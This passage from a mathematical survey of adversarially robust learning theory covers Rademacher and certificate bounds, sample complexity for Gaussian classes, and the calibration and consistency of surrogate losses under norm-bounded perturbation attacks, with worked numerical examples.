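where L depends on the attacker's cost. For d = 3,072 and n = 50,000, n^(−1/d) is 0.996, and the factor in front is at least 120,000 times M₃. Halving the bound would take 2^3,072 times as much data.

A second version replaces d with the intrinsic dimension of the data, which for images may be far smaller than the number of pixels. If it were about 20, the rate with 50,000 examples would be 50,000^(−1/20), or 0.58 before constants, and reaching 0.1 would take 10^20 examples. The rate is this slow because the bound assumes nothing about the classifier. Kim and Kwon leave neural networks and the surrogate losses that people use in training to future work.

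### Concave certificates and the extra complexity of an attack

In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) returns to neural networks and asks how much complexity the attacker adds to what was already there. Chu starts with a rate function, which gives the most that the loss at a given example can rise when the input moves by at most t. The smallest concave function that lies above the rate functions of all the training examples bounds the rise in average loss when the data distribution shifts by a Wasserstein distance of t. This works even for losses that are infinitely steep at some points, where the usual approach of multiplying t by the steepest slope gives no bound.

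For Rademacher complexity, the robust loss is the plain loss plus the rise. So the adversarial and ordinary complexities differ by at most the complexity of the rises, which is at most the largest average rise the attacker can cause for any classifier in the class. For a network with ReLU activations and a loss of slope 1, this gives

|R_adv − R_ord| ≤ r · max Π‖W_j‖,

where the norms measure how much each layer can stretch a perturbation. The width, the depth and the size of the inputs have all gone from the right-hand side. So has n, and that is the drawback.

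For the earlier network with 100 hidden units and Frobenius norms of at most 1, now with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, Chu's inequality bounds the extra complexity by 0.5. The covering theorem bounds the whole complexity by about 4,450 at n = 50,000, and its bound wouldn't fall to 0.5 until n reached about four trillion.

The ordinary complexity, which is about 55.4 × √2/223.6 ≈ 0.35 by the Golowich bound if its unstated constant is 1, must still be added, for a total of 0.85. With a robust margin of ρ = 5 on most of the training examples, the complexity term in the error bound would be 2 × 0.85/5 = 0.34. This is the only calculation here for a nonlinear network that gives a value below 1 without an impossible sample size.

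The inequality expresses the idea that a network is hard to attack if its output can't change quickly as its input changes. It isn't a practical guarantee, for two reasons. The attacker's contribution to the bound is 0.2 here, and more data doesn't reduce it. The bound also requires large margins from small weights, but measurements by Xiao and colleagues show that adversarial training increases the ratio of weight norms to margin.

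Chu presents the trade more favourably, by letting the radius shrink with the sample like n^(−1/d), the rate at which a sample approaches its population. For a network the size of GPT-3 and a billion samples, the paper compares 0.998 on this basis with 8.13 for the architectural factor in the covering bound. But this substitution answers a question about sampling error. An attacker's radius is a fact about the attacker, and collecting more data doesn't shrink it. (Both figures also leave out the weight norms.)

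Chu tested the claim about architecture on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The experiments trained convolutional networks on only 1,000 images with one-step attacks in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, repeated each setting ten times, and measured the gap between training and test accuracy. The gap did not increase sharply as the networks widened or as they deepened from two to six layers. It was larger for 196-pixel images than for 3,136-pixel images.

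That last finding runs counter to the result of Yin and colleagues, whose experimental design Chu built on and who found that the robust gap grows with the input dimension. The two findings may be compatible, because resizing a digit changes how much detail the image contains as well as how many pixels it has. One-step attacks also leave an attack gap, whose size may depend on the architecture. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that width and depth matter less than the covering bound suggests, at least for 1,000 digits and weak attacks, but it provides little evidence about how the true robust error depends on dimension.

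## Gaussian data: how many samples robustness requires

The upper bounds for deep networks are too loose to show whether robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning. A lower bound can show this because it applies to every training method, but proving one requires a fully specified distribution. The usual choice is two Gaussians, one per class. This choice also lets us calculate the robust error of some trained classifiers exactly, and so measure how loose an upper bound is.

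### One sample for accuracy, more for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, use the following model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the input is x = yμ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each of the d coordinates. The mean vector μ has length √d, so a typical coordinate carries a signal of size 1. Write Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. The dual-norm formula then gives the exact robust error of any linear classifier w:

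robust error = Q( (w·μ − r‖w‖_q) / (σ‖w‖₂) ).

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 6, and the learner sees a single example and uses w = yx. Then w is μ plus noise six times as large in each coordinate, but w·μ is about 10,000 and ‖w‖₂ is about 608, so the ordinary error is only about Q(2.74), or 0.3%. The noise mostly cancels when the classifier sums 10,000 coordinates, whereas the effects of an ℓ∞ attack of radius r add up and lower the score by r‖w‖₁. If the coordinates of μ are roughly normal, ‖w‖₁ is about 48,500, so a radius of only 0.21 raises the robust error to about one half.

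A better method might do better than w = yx, but Schmidt and colleagues proved a limit for all methods, including nonlinear ones with unlimited computing power. If μ has independent standard normal coordinates and

n ≤ r²σ² / (8 log d),

then the expected robust error is at least (1 − 1/d)/2. With σ equal to a constant times d^(1/4), this means that robustness requires at least on the order of r²√d/log d samples.

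In the proof, multiplying each training input by its label gives n noisy copies of μ. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of μ given these copies is Gaussian, centred at m, which is n/(n + σ²) times their average. Given the training data, a new positive example is therefore Gaussian with centre m, and a new negative example has the same distribution but with centre −m. If every coordinate of m is at most r in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. The two classes then have identical distributions, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

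The remaining step is to find how large m is. Its coordinates are independent normals with variance n/(n + σ²), so

expected robust error ≥ ½ P[ √(n/(n + σ²)) × max |v_i| ≤ r ],

where v_1, …, v_d are standard normals. The largest |v_i| is about √(2 log d), which is where the logarithm comes from. The attack uses one fixed shift per class, so the same perturbation works on every example and against every classifier.

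At d = 10,000, σ = 6 and r = 0.75, this formula gives a lower bound of 47% on the robust error of any method trained on one example. A classifier that used the true μ would have almost zero robust error at that radius. At d = 100 million and σ = 60, training on one example still gives about 0.3% ordinary error, but any method trained on 50 examples has an expected robust error of at least 49%.

### The noise level behind the √d

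If σ is held fixed, the lower bound r²σ²/(8 log d) shrinks as the dimension d grows. The √d growth appears because Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow like d^(1/4), which is about the most noise at which a classifier trained on one sample still has good ordinary accuracy.

The main theorems leave the constants in these conditions unspecified. The appendix gives explicit versions, but their upper and lower bounds are far apart. For 1% ordinary error from one example, the proof requires σ ≤ d^(1/4)/10.7, which is 0.93 at d = 10,000, whereas the direct calculation above would allow about 6.5. For 1% robust error, the upper bound requires σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 and 64r²√d examples. At d = 10,000 and r = 1/4, that is 400 examples with σ at most 0.31. The simplified lower bound at σ = 0.31 is 0.00008 examples, which is too small to be informative.

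That case actually requires only one example. The more general theorem from which Schmidt and colleagues derive the figure of 400 guarantees 1% robust error from a single example at any radius up to about 0.298. So the growth with √d is real when d is large and the noise is high, but the simplified bounds are nearly useless at d = 10,000, and the exact probability formula is much better.

The number of samples needed for robustness also depends on the data distribution. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model whose inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, where each entry agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. But if a classifier first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1, it removes every ℓ∞ perturbation with r < 1, and one example is then enough. In their 2018 experiments,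 adding a layer that did this kind of rounding greatly reduced the data needed on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Robust accuracy needed more data than ordinary accuracy on all the image sets tested. The extra data may not need labels, however. Three papers from 2019 showed that, given enough unlabelled inputs, a learner can reach high robust accuracy with no more labels than ordinary learning needs.

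### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

The first lower bound mixes how hard the attacked problem is with how much data a learner needs to get close to the best possible classifier. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) separates the two, and allows any mean μ, any invertible noise covariance Σ, and any ℓp attack.

Let the attacker shift the class means towards each other, from ±μ to ±(μ − z), with ‖z‖_p ≤ r. Choose z to make the shifted means as close as possible, where distance is measured relative to the noise. The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio is the distance that remains,

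S = 2 √( (μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z) ).

Bhagoji and co-authors proved in 2019 that the lowest robust error of any classifier is then exactly Q(S/2), and that a linear classifier achieves it. Without an attacker, z = 0 and S is the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio.

Two problems with the same ordinary signal-to-noise ratio can have very different best robust errors. For example, suppose d = 10,000, the noise is unit, and the ℓ∞ attack has radius 0.06. If every coordinate of μ is 0.06, then μ has length 6 and the ordinary error can be about one in a billion, but the attacker can cancel μ entirely, so the best robust error is 50%. If μ is (6, 0, …, 0), the attacker can only reduce the 6 to 5.94, and the best robust error is still about one in a billion.

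Dan and colleagues proved that the excess robust error, over and above Q(S/2), has an optimal rate of about

e^(−S²/8) × d/n.

An efficient method achieves it up to a factor of S and a constant by estimating the mean and covariance, solving for the attacker's best shift z, and building the corresponding linear classifier. The matching lower bound holds for every method, up to lower-order terms in the exponent. Its proof shows that a robust problem with ratio S is at least as hard as some ordinary problem whose ordinary ratio is S.

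The extra factor of √d therefore disappears once the ratio is fixed, and robust and ordinary learning both need a number of examples proportional to d. The attack makes learning harder by making the classes overlap more. For an ℓ2 attack and unit noise, the shifted mean has length ‖μ‖₂ − r, so the attack multiplies the excess error by about exp(r‖μ‖₂ − r²/2). With ‖μ‖₂ = 3, this factor is 2.4 at r = 0.3 and 12 at r = 1. With ‖μ‖₂ = 10 and r = 5, it is about 10^16, but the robust excess error is still only about 0.000004 × d/n.

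The two results are compatible because they cover different sample sizes. The method of Dan and colleagues inverts an estimated covariance matrix, which requires more than d examples. Schmidt and colleagues ask when a learner can do better than guessing if the classes are very far apart and there are far fewer than d examples.

Averaging the labelled inputs, as Schmidt and colleagues do, can also leave an error that no amount of data removes. The average converges to μ, which is the best direction without an attacker but often not under attack. Dan and colleagues simulated this with d = 50, unit noise, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and a mean of (1.1, 0.1, …, 0.1). The attacker can cancel every coordinate of the mean except the first, so the best classifier uses only that one and has a robust error of 15.9%. Setting w = μ in the error formula gives 19.9%, so even with unlimited data, averaging has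 an error about four percentage points above the optimum.

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) obtains the same 1/n rate for a simplified transformer that receives N labelled examples along with the input to classify. After adversarial training on many Gaussian problems, which are rotated copies of one another, the transformer can classify inputs from a new problem using unperturbed examples, without changing its weights. Its excess robust error is of order 1/N if the network is deep enough and the ℓ2 attacks are smaller than ‖μ‖₂. The constant may depend on d, so the theorem does not give a sample size for a particular dimension.

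### Exact error when n and d grow together

Rates leave out constants and describe the best method, which may not be adversarial training. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) calculates the error of adversarial training itself for linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes, as n and d go to infinity with n/d fixed.

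By the Gaussian error formula, the robust error depends on w only through w·μ, ‖w‖_q and the size of the noise in the score. These three numbers are random because the training set is random, but each converges to a fixed value in the limit. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find these values by solving an optimisation problem over a few scalars instead of the original problem over d weights. Their simulations closely match the predicted curves.

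The first thing to calculate is whether some linear classifier gets every training example right under attack. For ℓ2 attacks and unit noise, this happens with probability approaching one if n/d is below a threshold, and with probability approaching zero if it is above. After a change of variables, the threshold is 1/M(r), where

M(r) = min over c of E[ max(0, ξ + r − c‖μ‖₂)² ] / (1 − c²).

Here ξ is a standard normal variable and c is the cosine of the angle between w and μ. For ‖μ‖₂ = 2, the threshold is about 21 examples per dimension at r = 0, 6 at r = 0.5, and 2.1 at r = 1.

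Below the threshold, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the classifier with the largest robust margin. For an ℓ2 attack, this is also the classifier that training without an attack would find, because the attack lowers every unit-norm classifier's margin by the same r. The largest margin on the training set is the r at which the threshold equals n/d, and the minimising c gives the robust error Q(c‖μ‖₂ − r). For ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and an attack of radius 0.25, the best possible robust error is 4.0%, and the formulas give:

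| Examples per dimension | Largest training margin | Robust error of adversarial training | Robust error of averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 9.8% | 5.1% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 8.7% | 4.4% |

Averaging is about twice as good here, since μ is the best direction with or without the attack. The largest-margin classifier depends heavily on the few hardest training examples, which are mostly noise. Comparing upper bounds can't establish this difference, because a method with a higher upper bound doesn't necessarily have a higher error.

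With six training examples per dimension, the Rademacher bound for linear classifiers on the same data is never below 1, while the true error is 8.7%. Unit-norm weights have a complexity of about √(d/n), so the bound is the share of training examples with robust margin below ρ, plus 2√(d/n)/ρ, ignoring terms that vanish for large d. The second term is 0.82/ρ here. A small ρ makes the second term too large, and a large ρ makes the first too large, so no choice of ρ brings the total below 1.

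For the bound to guarantee 8.7%, even for the ideal classifier w = μ/‖μ‖₂, there would have to be about 144,000 examples per dimension. Adversarial training achieves it with six. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the upper bound also covers data that aren't Gaussian and every other classifier in the class.)

The exact results also depend on the attacker's norm. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that below the separability threshold, adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks but does not affect it for ℓ2 attacks. Above the threshold, training against ℓ2 attacks improves ordinary accuracy, while training against ℓ∞ attacks first raises it and then lowers it as the training radius grows.

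In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) derive similar formulas for data drawn from a single Gaussian, with labels from a noisy linear rule. They use the formulas to choose a penalty on the weights, and find that penalising the norm dual to the attack norm can improve both robustness and accuracy. Rademacher bounds had already suggested the dual norm. The choice of penalty matters more as the attack radius grows, especially when data are scarce.

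### Exact curves during training

These formulas describe training that has run to completion. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, July 2026) instead tracks the classifier step by step during training. It analyses stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at every step, so the number of steps K equals the number of examples n. There is no sampling gap because no example is reused, and no attack gap because the inner maximisation is exact.

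With step size α/d, a single step barely changes the weights, but their overall statistics change noticeably over d steps. Let t = k/d after k steps. In the general case, Sabelli tracks the weights along each of the d eigenvectors of the noise covariance with a system of coupled differential equations. For balanced classes at ±μ with unit noise, the system reduces to two equations, for a = w·μ and N = ‖w‖₂:

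da/dt = α ( ‖μ‖₂² E[g] + (a/N) E[g(ξ − r)] )

d(N²)/dt = 2α E[g z] + α² E[g²].

Here z = a + Nξ − rN is the worst-case score of a random example, and g = −ℓ′(z) is how strongly that example affects the weight update. In the first equation, the term with ‖μ‖₂² turns the weight vector towards μ. The α² term in the second comes from the noise in individual examples, which lengthens the weight vector without improving its direction. The robust error at time t is Q(a/N − r).

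The equations give the expected result in a simple case. With r = 0, the linear loss ℓ(z) = −z and weights that start very close to zero, g is always 1 and the solution is a/N = ‖μ‖₂²/√(‖μ‖₂² + 1/t). Since 1/t = d/n, this equals the value for averaging n examples, as expected when each step adds a multiple of yx to the weights.

Sabelli's theorem guarantees that over any fixed multiple of d steps, quantities such as the robust loss stay within C d^(−ε) of the predicted curve, for any ε < 1/2, with probability approaching one. It requires two Gaussian classes with bounded means and shared covariance eigenvectors, an ℓ2 attack, a nonzero start, and a sufficiently smooth loss that doesn't grow too fast. C doesn't depend on d, but the theorem gives no value for it, so the evidence for accuracy at any particular dimension comes from simulations. In simulations on Gaussian data, the robust loss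 concentrated around the predicted curve as d increased, for both logistic regression and least squares.

Least squares shows most clearly what the attack does to training. It acts approximately like a changing step size combined with a changing ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared length of the weights). With q the ratio of the weights' length to the typical prediction error, the step size is multiplied by 1 + 0.80rq, and the ridge penalty is

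λ = (r² + 0.80r/q) / (1 + 0.80rq).

At r = 0.5 and q = 1, the effective step size is 40% larger and λ is 0.46. If λ settled at that value, the weights would shrink by about a third along directions where the inputs have variance 1, and by more than four-fifths where the variance is 0.1. For least squares with a single Gaussian class, Sabelli also proves that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the robust optimum. As the weights approach the optimum, the largest step size that still brings them closer falls to zero, whereas a constant step size is enough in noiseless least squares without an attack.

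## From the training loss to the error rate

The Gaussian formulas give the robust error directly. Most training theorems bound only the robust loss, which must then be converted into a bound on the robust error. Dividing the loss by ℓ(0) gives a useful error bound when the robust loss is close to zero, but noisy labels or overlapping perturbation balls can make such a low loss impossible. If the lowest robust logistic loss that any classifier can reach is 0.5, this error bound is at least 72% even for a perfectly trained classifier.

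A more useful theorem would bound how far the robust error of f can be from the lowest possible when its robust loss L(f) is near the lowest possible. Let L* be the lowest robust loss of any classifier and, for now, let OPT be the lowest robust error of any classifier. The theorem would then bound the gap between the robust error of f and OPT when, for example, L(f) is within 0.01 of L*. For all the usual convex losses, a small enough gap in loss guarantees a small gap in error when there is no attacker, but this guarantee can fail completely when there is one.

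### Two inputs that defeat the logistic loss

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, give an example with just two inputs, −1 and +1. Each carries both labels equally often, and the attacker can move either input onto the other. (A score of exactly zero has to count as a prediction here, say of +1, and not as a mistake for both labels.)

If a classifier gives both inputs the same score, the attacker cannot change its predictions, and half of them are wrong. No classifier does better, so OPT is 1/2. A score of zero everywhere achieves the lowest robust loss, log 2 ≈ 0.693.

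Now give the input +1 a score of ε and the input −1 a score of −ε. Whatever the label, the attacker picks the input whose score has the wrong sign, so the worst-case loss of every example is log(1 + e^ε). At ε = 0.01 this is 0.698, only 0.005 above the minimum. But the attacker succeeds every time, so the robust error is 1. As ε shrinks, the excess loss goes to zero and the robust error stays at 1. (Li and Telgarsky print the average of ℓ(ε) and ℓ(−ε) as the robust loss, which is the loss without an attacker. The conclusion is the same with the right value.)

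This can happen even without label noise. If the input +1 always has label +1 and the input −1 always has label −1, all of these numbers stay the same, and the classifier with scores ±ε now classifies every unperturbed input correctly.

### Calibration and consistency

Consistency fails here. A surrogate loss is consistent for a data distribution if, for every sequence of classifiers whose robust loss tends to L*, the robust error tends to OPT. Calibration is the same requirement for a single input x. If the label at x is +1 with probability u, a nearly minimal loss at x must imply a nearly minimal error at x.

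Without an attacker, and with no restriction on the classifier, calibration and consistency are equivalent, because a learner can choose the best score for each input separately. A convex loss that is differentiable at zero then has both properties exactly when its derivative there is negative, as it is for the logistic and hinge losses. With an attacker, the score at one input affects the robust loss at all the others within reach, so the learner can no longer choose each score separately. Calibration is then still necessary for consistency, but in general it isn't sufficient.

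Convex losses fail even at calibration. If an input's label is a coin flip, a score of zero minimizes the expected loss, because the average of ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z) is never below ℓ(0) for a convex loss. A classifier whose scores are tiny but change sign inside the perturbation ball therefore has almost the minimal loss, yet the attacker can always make it err. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, used this to prove that no convex loss is consistent for every distribution. Non-convex losses can fail in the same way. For the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^z), the losses at z and −z always add up to 1, so zero is still among the best scores.

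Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers. Their intuition was that when the label is nearly a coin flip, a convex loss favours scores close to the decision boundary, where an attacker can change the prediction. In their illustration, a hinge loss left 10.4% of examples close enough to the boundary to be attacked, compared with 1.2% for a calibrated nonconvex loss, although the hinge loss gave the lower ordinary error. They later rewrote the paper because it had used the wrong definition of calibration and had wrongly stated that calibration always implies consistency, but the negative result still held.

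*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extended the negative result to neural networks and to the worst-case convex losses that adversarial training minimises. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi, Mao and colleagues, 2021) strengthened that result by showing that convex losses also fail a weaker form of calibration.

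Meunier and colleagues object that all of these papers count a score of zero as a mistake for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an attacker, because the best score at an input with balanced labels is zero, and a classifier that outputs zero would be wrong all the time instead of half the time. The objection is fair, but convex losses fail under either convention, as the two-input example above shows.

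### The exact criterion

Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, settled which losses are consistent for every distribution. Let

C*(u) = min over z of u ℓ(z) + (1 − u) ℓ(−z)

be the lowest average loss at an input whose label is +1 with probability u. For any continuous, non-increasing loss that tends to zero at high scores, the loss is consistent under attack for all distributions if and only if

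C*(1/2) < ℓ(0).

In words, when the label is a coin flip, committing to one answer must cost less than sitting on the fence.

For the logistic loss, ℓ(0) and C*(1/2) are both 0.693, and for the hinge loss both are 1, so neither loss is consistent. Shifting the sigmoid loss to the right, to 1/(1 + e^(z−1)), raises ℓ(0) to 0.731 and leaves C*(1/2) at 0.5, so the shifted version satisfies the condition. The ramp loss from the complexity bounds, which this literature calls the ρ-margin loss, also satisfies it. A score of ρ gives a loss of 0 for one label and 1 for the other, an average of 1/2, while ℓ(0) = 1.

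The proof that the criterion suffices relies on a minimax theorem. Suppose the attacker has to commit to a way of moving the data before seeing the classifier. By the theorem, the best such attack forces the learner's loss just as high as an attacker who sees the classifier first. Fix one of these best attacks. If a classifier's robust loss is nearly minimal, then

- the classifier is nearly optimal, in the ordinary sense, on the data as moved by the fixed attack, and
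- the fixed attack hurts this classifier almost as much as an attack designed specifically against it.

If C*(1/2) < ℓ(0), scores near zero are never close to optimal, whatever the label probabilities, so almost all of the moved data have scores at least some distance c from zero. If the fixed attack moves a positive example to a point with a score above c, but another allowed point has a negative score, moving the example to that other point would raise the loss by at least ℓ(0) − ℓ(c). Because the fixed attack already nearly maximizes the loss, this can happen on only a tiny share of examples. In the two-input example, by contrast, the scores approach zero, so successful and unsuccessful attacks produce almost the same loss.

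For the ρ-margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also give a rate, and the argument is short. At an input with label probability u, the lowest possible ρ-margin loss is the smaller of u and 1 − u, which is also the lowest possible error. By the minimax theorem, L* therefore equals OPT. The ρ-margin loss of an example is never below its error count, so subtracting gives

robust error of f − OPT ≤ L(f) − L*.

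An excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess robust error of at most 0.01.

The ρ-margin loss is hard to minimise because it is flat for margins below zero, so an example that the attacker can push well past the boundary contributes no gradient. A small ρ also makes the loss steep, which raises the complexity term 2R/ρ in the sampling bound. A nonconvex loss can still be trainable in special cases, such as a sigmoidal loss for linear classifiers with noisy labels, but no general theorem bounds the optimisation gap.

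### Restricted classes of classifiers

These results compare f with every possible classifier, but in practice f is chosen from a restricted class H, such as linear classifiers. A loss is H-consistent if approaching the lowest robust loss in H always means approaching the lowest robust error in H. This condition is harder to satisfy. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers with ‖w‖₂ = 1, no continuous loss, convex or not, is H-consistent for every distribution.

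One of their simulations shows how the failure happens. The inputs are spread evenly around the unit circle and the attacker has an ℓ2 radius of 0.707, so an example is safe only if its input lies within 45 degrees of w (for a positive label) or of −w (for a negative one). All labels in the right half of the circle are +1, all labels in the lower-left quarter are −1, and labels in the upper-left quarter are −1 three times out of four. The best w points up and to the right at 45 degrees, because then both safe zones contain only clean labels. Its robust error is 50%. But minimising a hinge, ramp, sigmoid or logistic loss produces a w at only 7 or 8 degrees, with a robust error of about 52.6%, because the noisy quarter also affects these losses. These figures come from 10 million samples, so more data wouldn't help. The ramp and sigmoid losses are calibrated for linear classifiers, so this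 is a direct counterexample to the claim that Bao and colleagues withdrew.

The problem can also arise when some classifier has zero robust error. In a second simulation, the positive inputs lie on a vertical line 0.109 to the right of the origin, extending upwards, and the negative inputs lie on one 0.109 to the left, extending downwards. The attack radius is 0.1, so w = (1, 0) narrowly resists every attack. Tilting w upwards by about 78 degrees raises the average correct-class score from 0.109 to about 0.51. Forms of the hinge and logistic losses are lowest at roughly that tilt, where the robust error is nearly 8%. A ρ-margin loss with ρ slightly above 0.1 is zero at a score of 0.109, so tilting can't lower it, and minimising it gives zero robust error.

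Awasthi, Frank and colleagues do prove that the worst-case ρ-margin loss is H-consistent under some conditions. The class must contain −f whenever it contains f, its lowest robust error must be zero, and it must contain a minimiser of the ordinary ρ-margin loss. One can also get a bound without these conditions, just from the fact that the ρ-margin loss is at least the error count. With OPT and L* now taken over H,

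robust error of f − OPT ≤ (L(f) − L*) + (L* − OPT).

The last bracket is the cost of the restriction. It is zero if H contains every positive multiple of each of its classifiers. To see why, take a classifier in H with nearly optimal robust error and multiply its scores by a huge number, so that almost every example with a positive robust margin ends up above ρ and has zero loss. A limit on the weights blocks this trick, and the sampling bounds for linear classifiers and networks need exactly such a limit. (Mao, Mohri and Zhong derived a related H-consistency bound in 2023 for a variant of the ρ-margin loss, as Frank and Niles-Weed note.)

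### Repairing the failure with a threshold

Should adversarial training give up the logistic loss, then? Li and Telgarsky think not. In the two-input example, the classifier with scores ±0.01 becomes optimal if it predicts +1 only for scores of at least 0.02, because it then makes the same prediction everywhere. They proved that some threshold always repairs the damage in this way. For the logistic loss and any classifier f,

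min over t of [robust error of f − t] − OPT ≤ 1.22 √(L(f) − L*).

The theorem allows any label noise and almost any set of perturbations. The constant is √6/2.

The reason is that the robust loss equals the integral, over all thresholds t, of a weighted robust error of f − t. Mistakes on positive examples have weight 1/(1 + e^t) and mistakes on negative examples have weight 1/(1 + e^(−t)), so both weights are about 1/2 near t = 0. In the two-input example, every threshold between −0.01 and 0.01 separates the two inputs and gives a weighted error of about 0.5, when 0.25 is possible. All other thresholds are optimal, so the excess loss is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005, as calculated earlier. A classifier with a small excess loss may therefore have a large excess error at threshold zero, but not at every threshold in a wide interval around zero.

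Finding a good threshold takes little computation. The perturbation that lowers a positive example's score the most is the same for every threshold t, as is the one that raises a negative example's score the most. One exact attack on each held-out example therefore gives the robust error at every threshold.

The square root weakens the bound even more. To guarantee an excess robust error of at most 0.01, the excess loss must be below 0.00007. If the sampling gap shrinks like 1/√n, halving the bound on the excess robust error takes sixteen times as much data. A better proof is unlikely to remove the square root, because convex losses with the curvature of the logistic loss have at best a square-root rate even without an attacker.

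### When the optimal classifier is unique

The other defence of convex losses is that the counterexamples are unusual. Natalie Frank proved in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) that, for data with a probability density, losses such as the logistic loss are consistent exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is unique.

Two classifiers that differ only at inputs no example can reach have the same robust error, so a definition of uniqueness has to allow for such differences. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) develops one that does. Each classifier is represented by the set of inputs where it predicts +1, and two optimal classifiers count as the same if every set that contains the intersection of their sets and lies within the union is also optimal. In the two-input example, "always +1" and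 "always −1" are both optimal, but the classifier that predicts +1 only at the input +1 lies between them and has a robust error of 1, so the optimum isn't unique.

An equivalent condition is that some optimal attack leaves no region of positive probability in which both labels are equally likely. For two one-dimensional Gaussian classes with equal variance and equal frequency, the optimum is unique when r is less than half the distance between the means. At larger radii the attacker can make the two classes coincide, so the logistic loss fails on this data only when no classifier can beat guessing.

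Uniqueness can fail for other distributions. Frank gives one where the best classifier is unique without an attacker but not at any positive radius. It is an open problem which well-behaved distributions have a unique best classifier under attack.

Even when the optimal classifier is unique, finite training can still leave a high robust error, because consistency only describes the limit. Suppose that 57% of the labels at each input in the two-input example are +1. Always predicting +1 is now the only optimal classifier, with a robust error of 43%, and the logistic loss is consistent. But the lowest robust loss is 0.683, only 0.0098 below log 2, so a classifier with tiny scores of opposite signs has an excess loss of less than 0.01 and a robust error of 100%. Training would have to reach a smaller excess loss than this before consistency offered any protection.

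### Rates for convex losses

Frank later turned this dependence on near-ties into explicit bounds. Suppose that under some optimal attack on the surrogate loss, the probability of the label +1 is at least c away from 1/2 at almost every input. This is the bounded (Massart) noise condition, applied to the data after the attack. Then

robust error of f − OPT ≤ 2.62 (L(f) − L*) / (ℓ(0) − C*(1/2 − c)),

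as long as the denominator is positive. The constant is (3 + √5)/2.

The proof compares the fixed optimal attack with the worst attack on f. If f makes a mistake on an example under both attacks or under neither, the ordinary bound without an attacker applies. Otherwise, f has a positive score under the fixed attack and a negative score under the worst one. If the positive score is well above zero, the difference in loss between the two attacks is large enough to account for the mistake. If it is just above zero, f is far less confident than the label probabilities justify, and its ordinary excess loss accounts for the mistake instead. The constant comes from choosing the threshold between these last two cases to balance their bounds, and Frank says it may not be the best possible.

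For example, suppose the inputs lie in two intervals more than 2r apart, with 75% positive labels in one and 25% in the other. The attacker gains nothing by moving inputs, so c = 1/4. For the logistic loss, the denominator is 0.131, and an excess loss of 0.01 allows an excess robust error of up to 0.20. For the hinge loss, the denominator is 0.5 and the bound is 0.052. With c = 0.07, as in the 57% example, the logistic bound is 2.7, which is too large to be useful, as it must be in that example.

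If OPT is zero, then L* is zero as well and the bound is simply L(f)/ℓ(0), or 0.014. (This doesn't conflict with the 8% robust error on the two vertical lines. Linear classifiers with unit weights can't bring the logistic loss anywhere near zero, so the excess loss there is large.)

When the optimum is unique but label probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1/2, Frank has a third bound. For the logistic loss and a small excess loss Δ, it is approximately

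6θ + 6√(−2e h log 2h), with θ = √(Δ/3).

Here h(θ) is roughly the probability that, after the optimal attack, the label's conditional probability is within θ of 1/2. More exactly, h is the smallest concave function that lies above that probability. The square root counts as 1 once h passes about 0.18. The bound goes to zero with the excess loss Δ, which proves consistency, but it does so very slowly. A concave function that rises from 0 to 1 as θ goes from 0 to 1/2 is at least 2θ, so at Δ = 0.01 the bound is above 6 for every distribution. Even in the best case, it falls below 1 only when Δ is under about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

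With an excess robust loss of 0.01, the guarantees compare as follows:

| Loss | What the guarantee requires | Excess robust error at most |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Well-chosen threshold | 0.12 |
| Logistic | OPT = 0 | 0.014 |
| Logistic | Labels split at least 75/25 after the attack | 0.20 |
| Logistic | Unique optimum only | No useful bound |
| Hinge | Labels split at least 75/25 after the attack | 0.052 |
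| ρ-margin | Nothing | 0.01 |

Frank's general theorem also covers the ρ-margin loss, with c = 0, but its bound there is 0.052, five times the bound from the direct argument. The table favors the ρ-margin loss in one respect, because an excess of 0.01 may be much harder to reach with a nonconvex loss than with a convex one.

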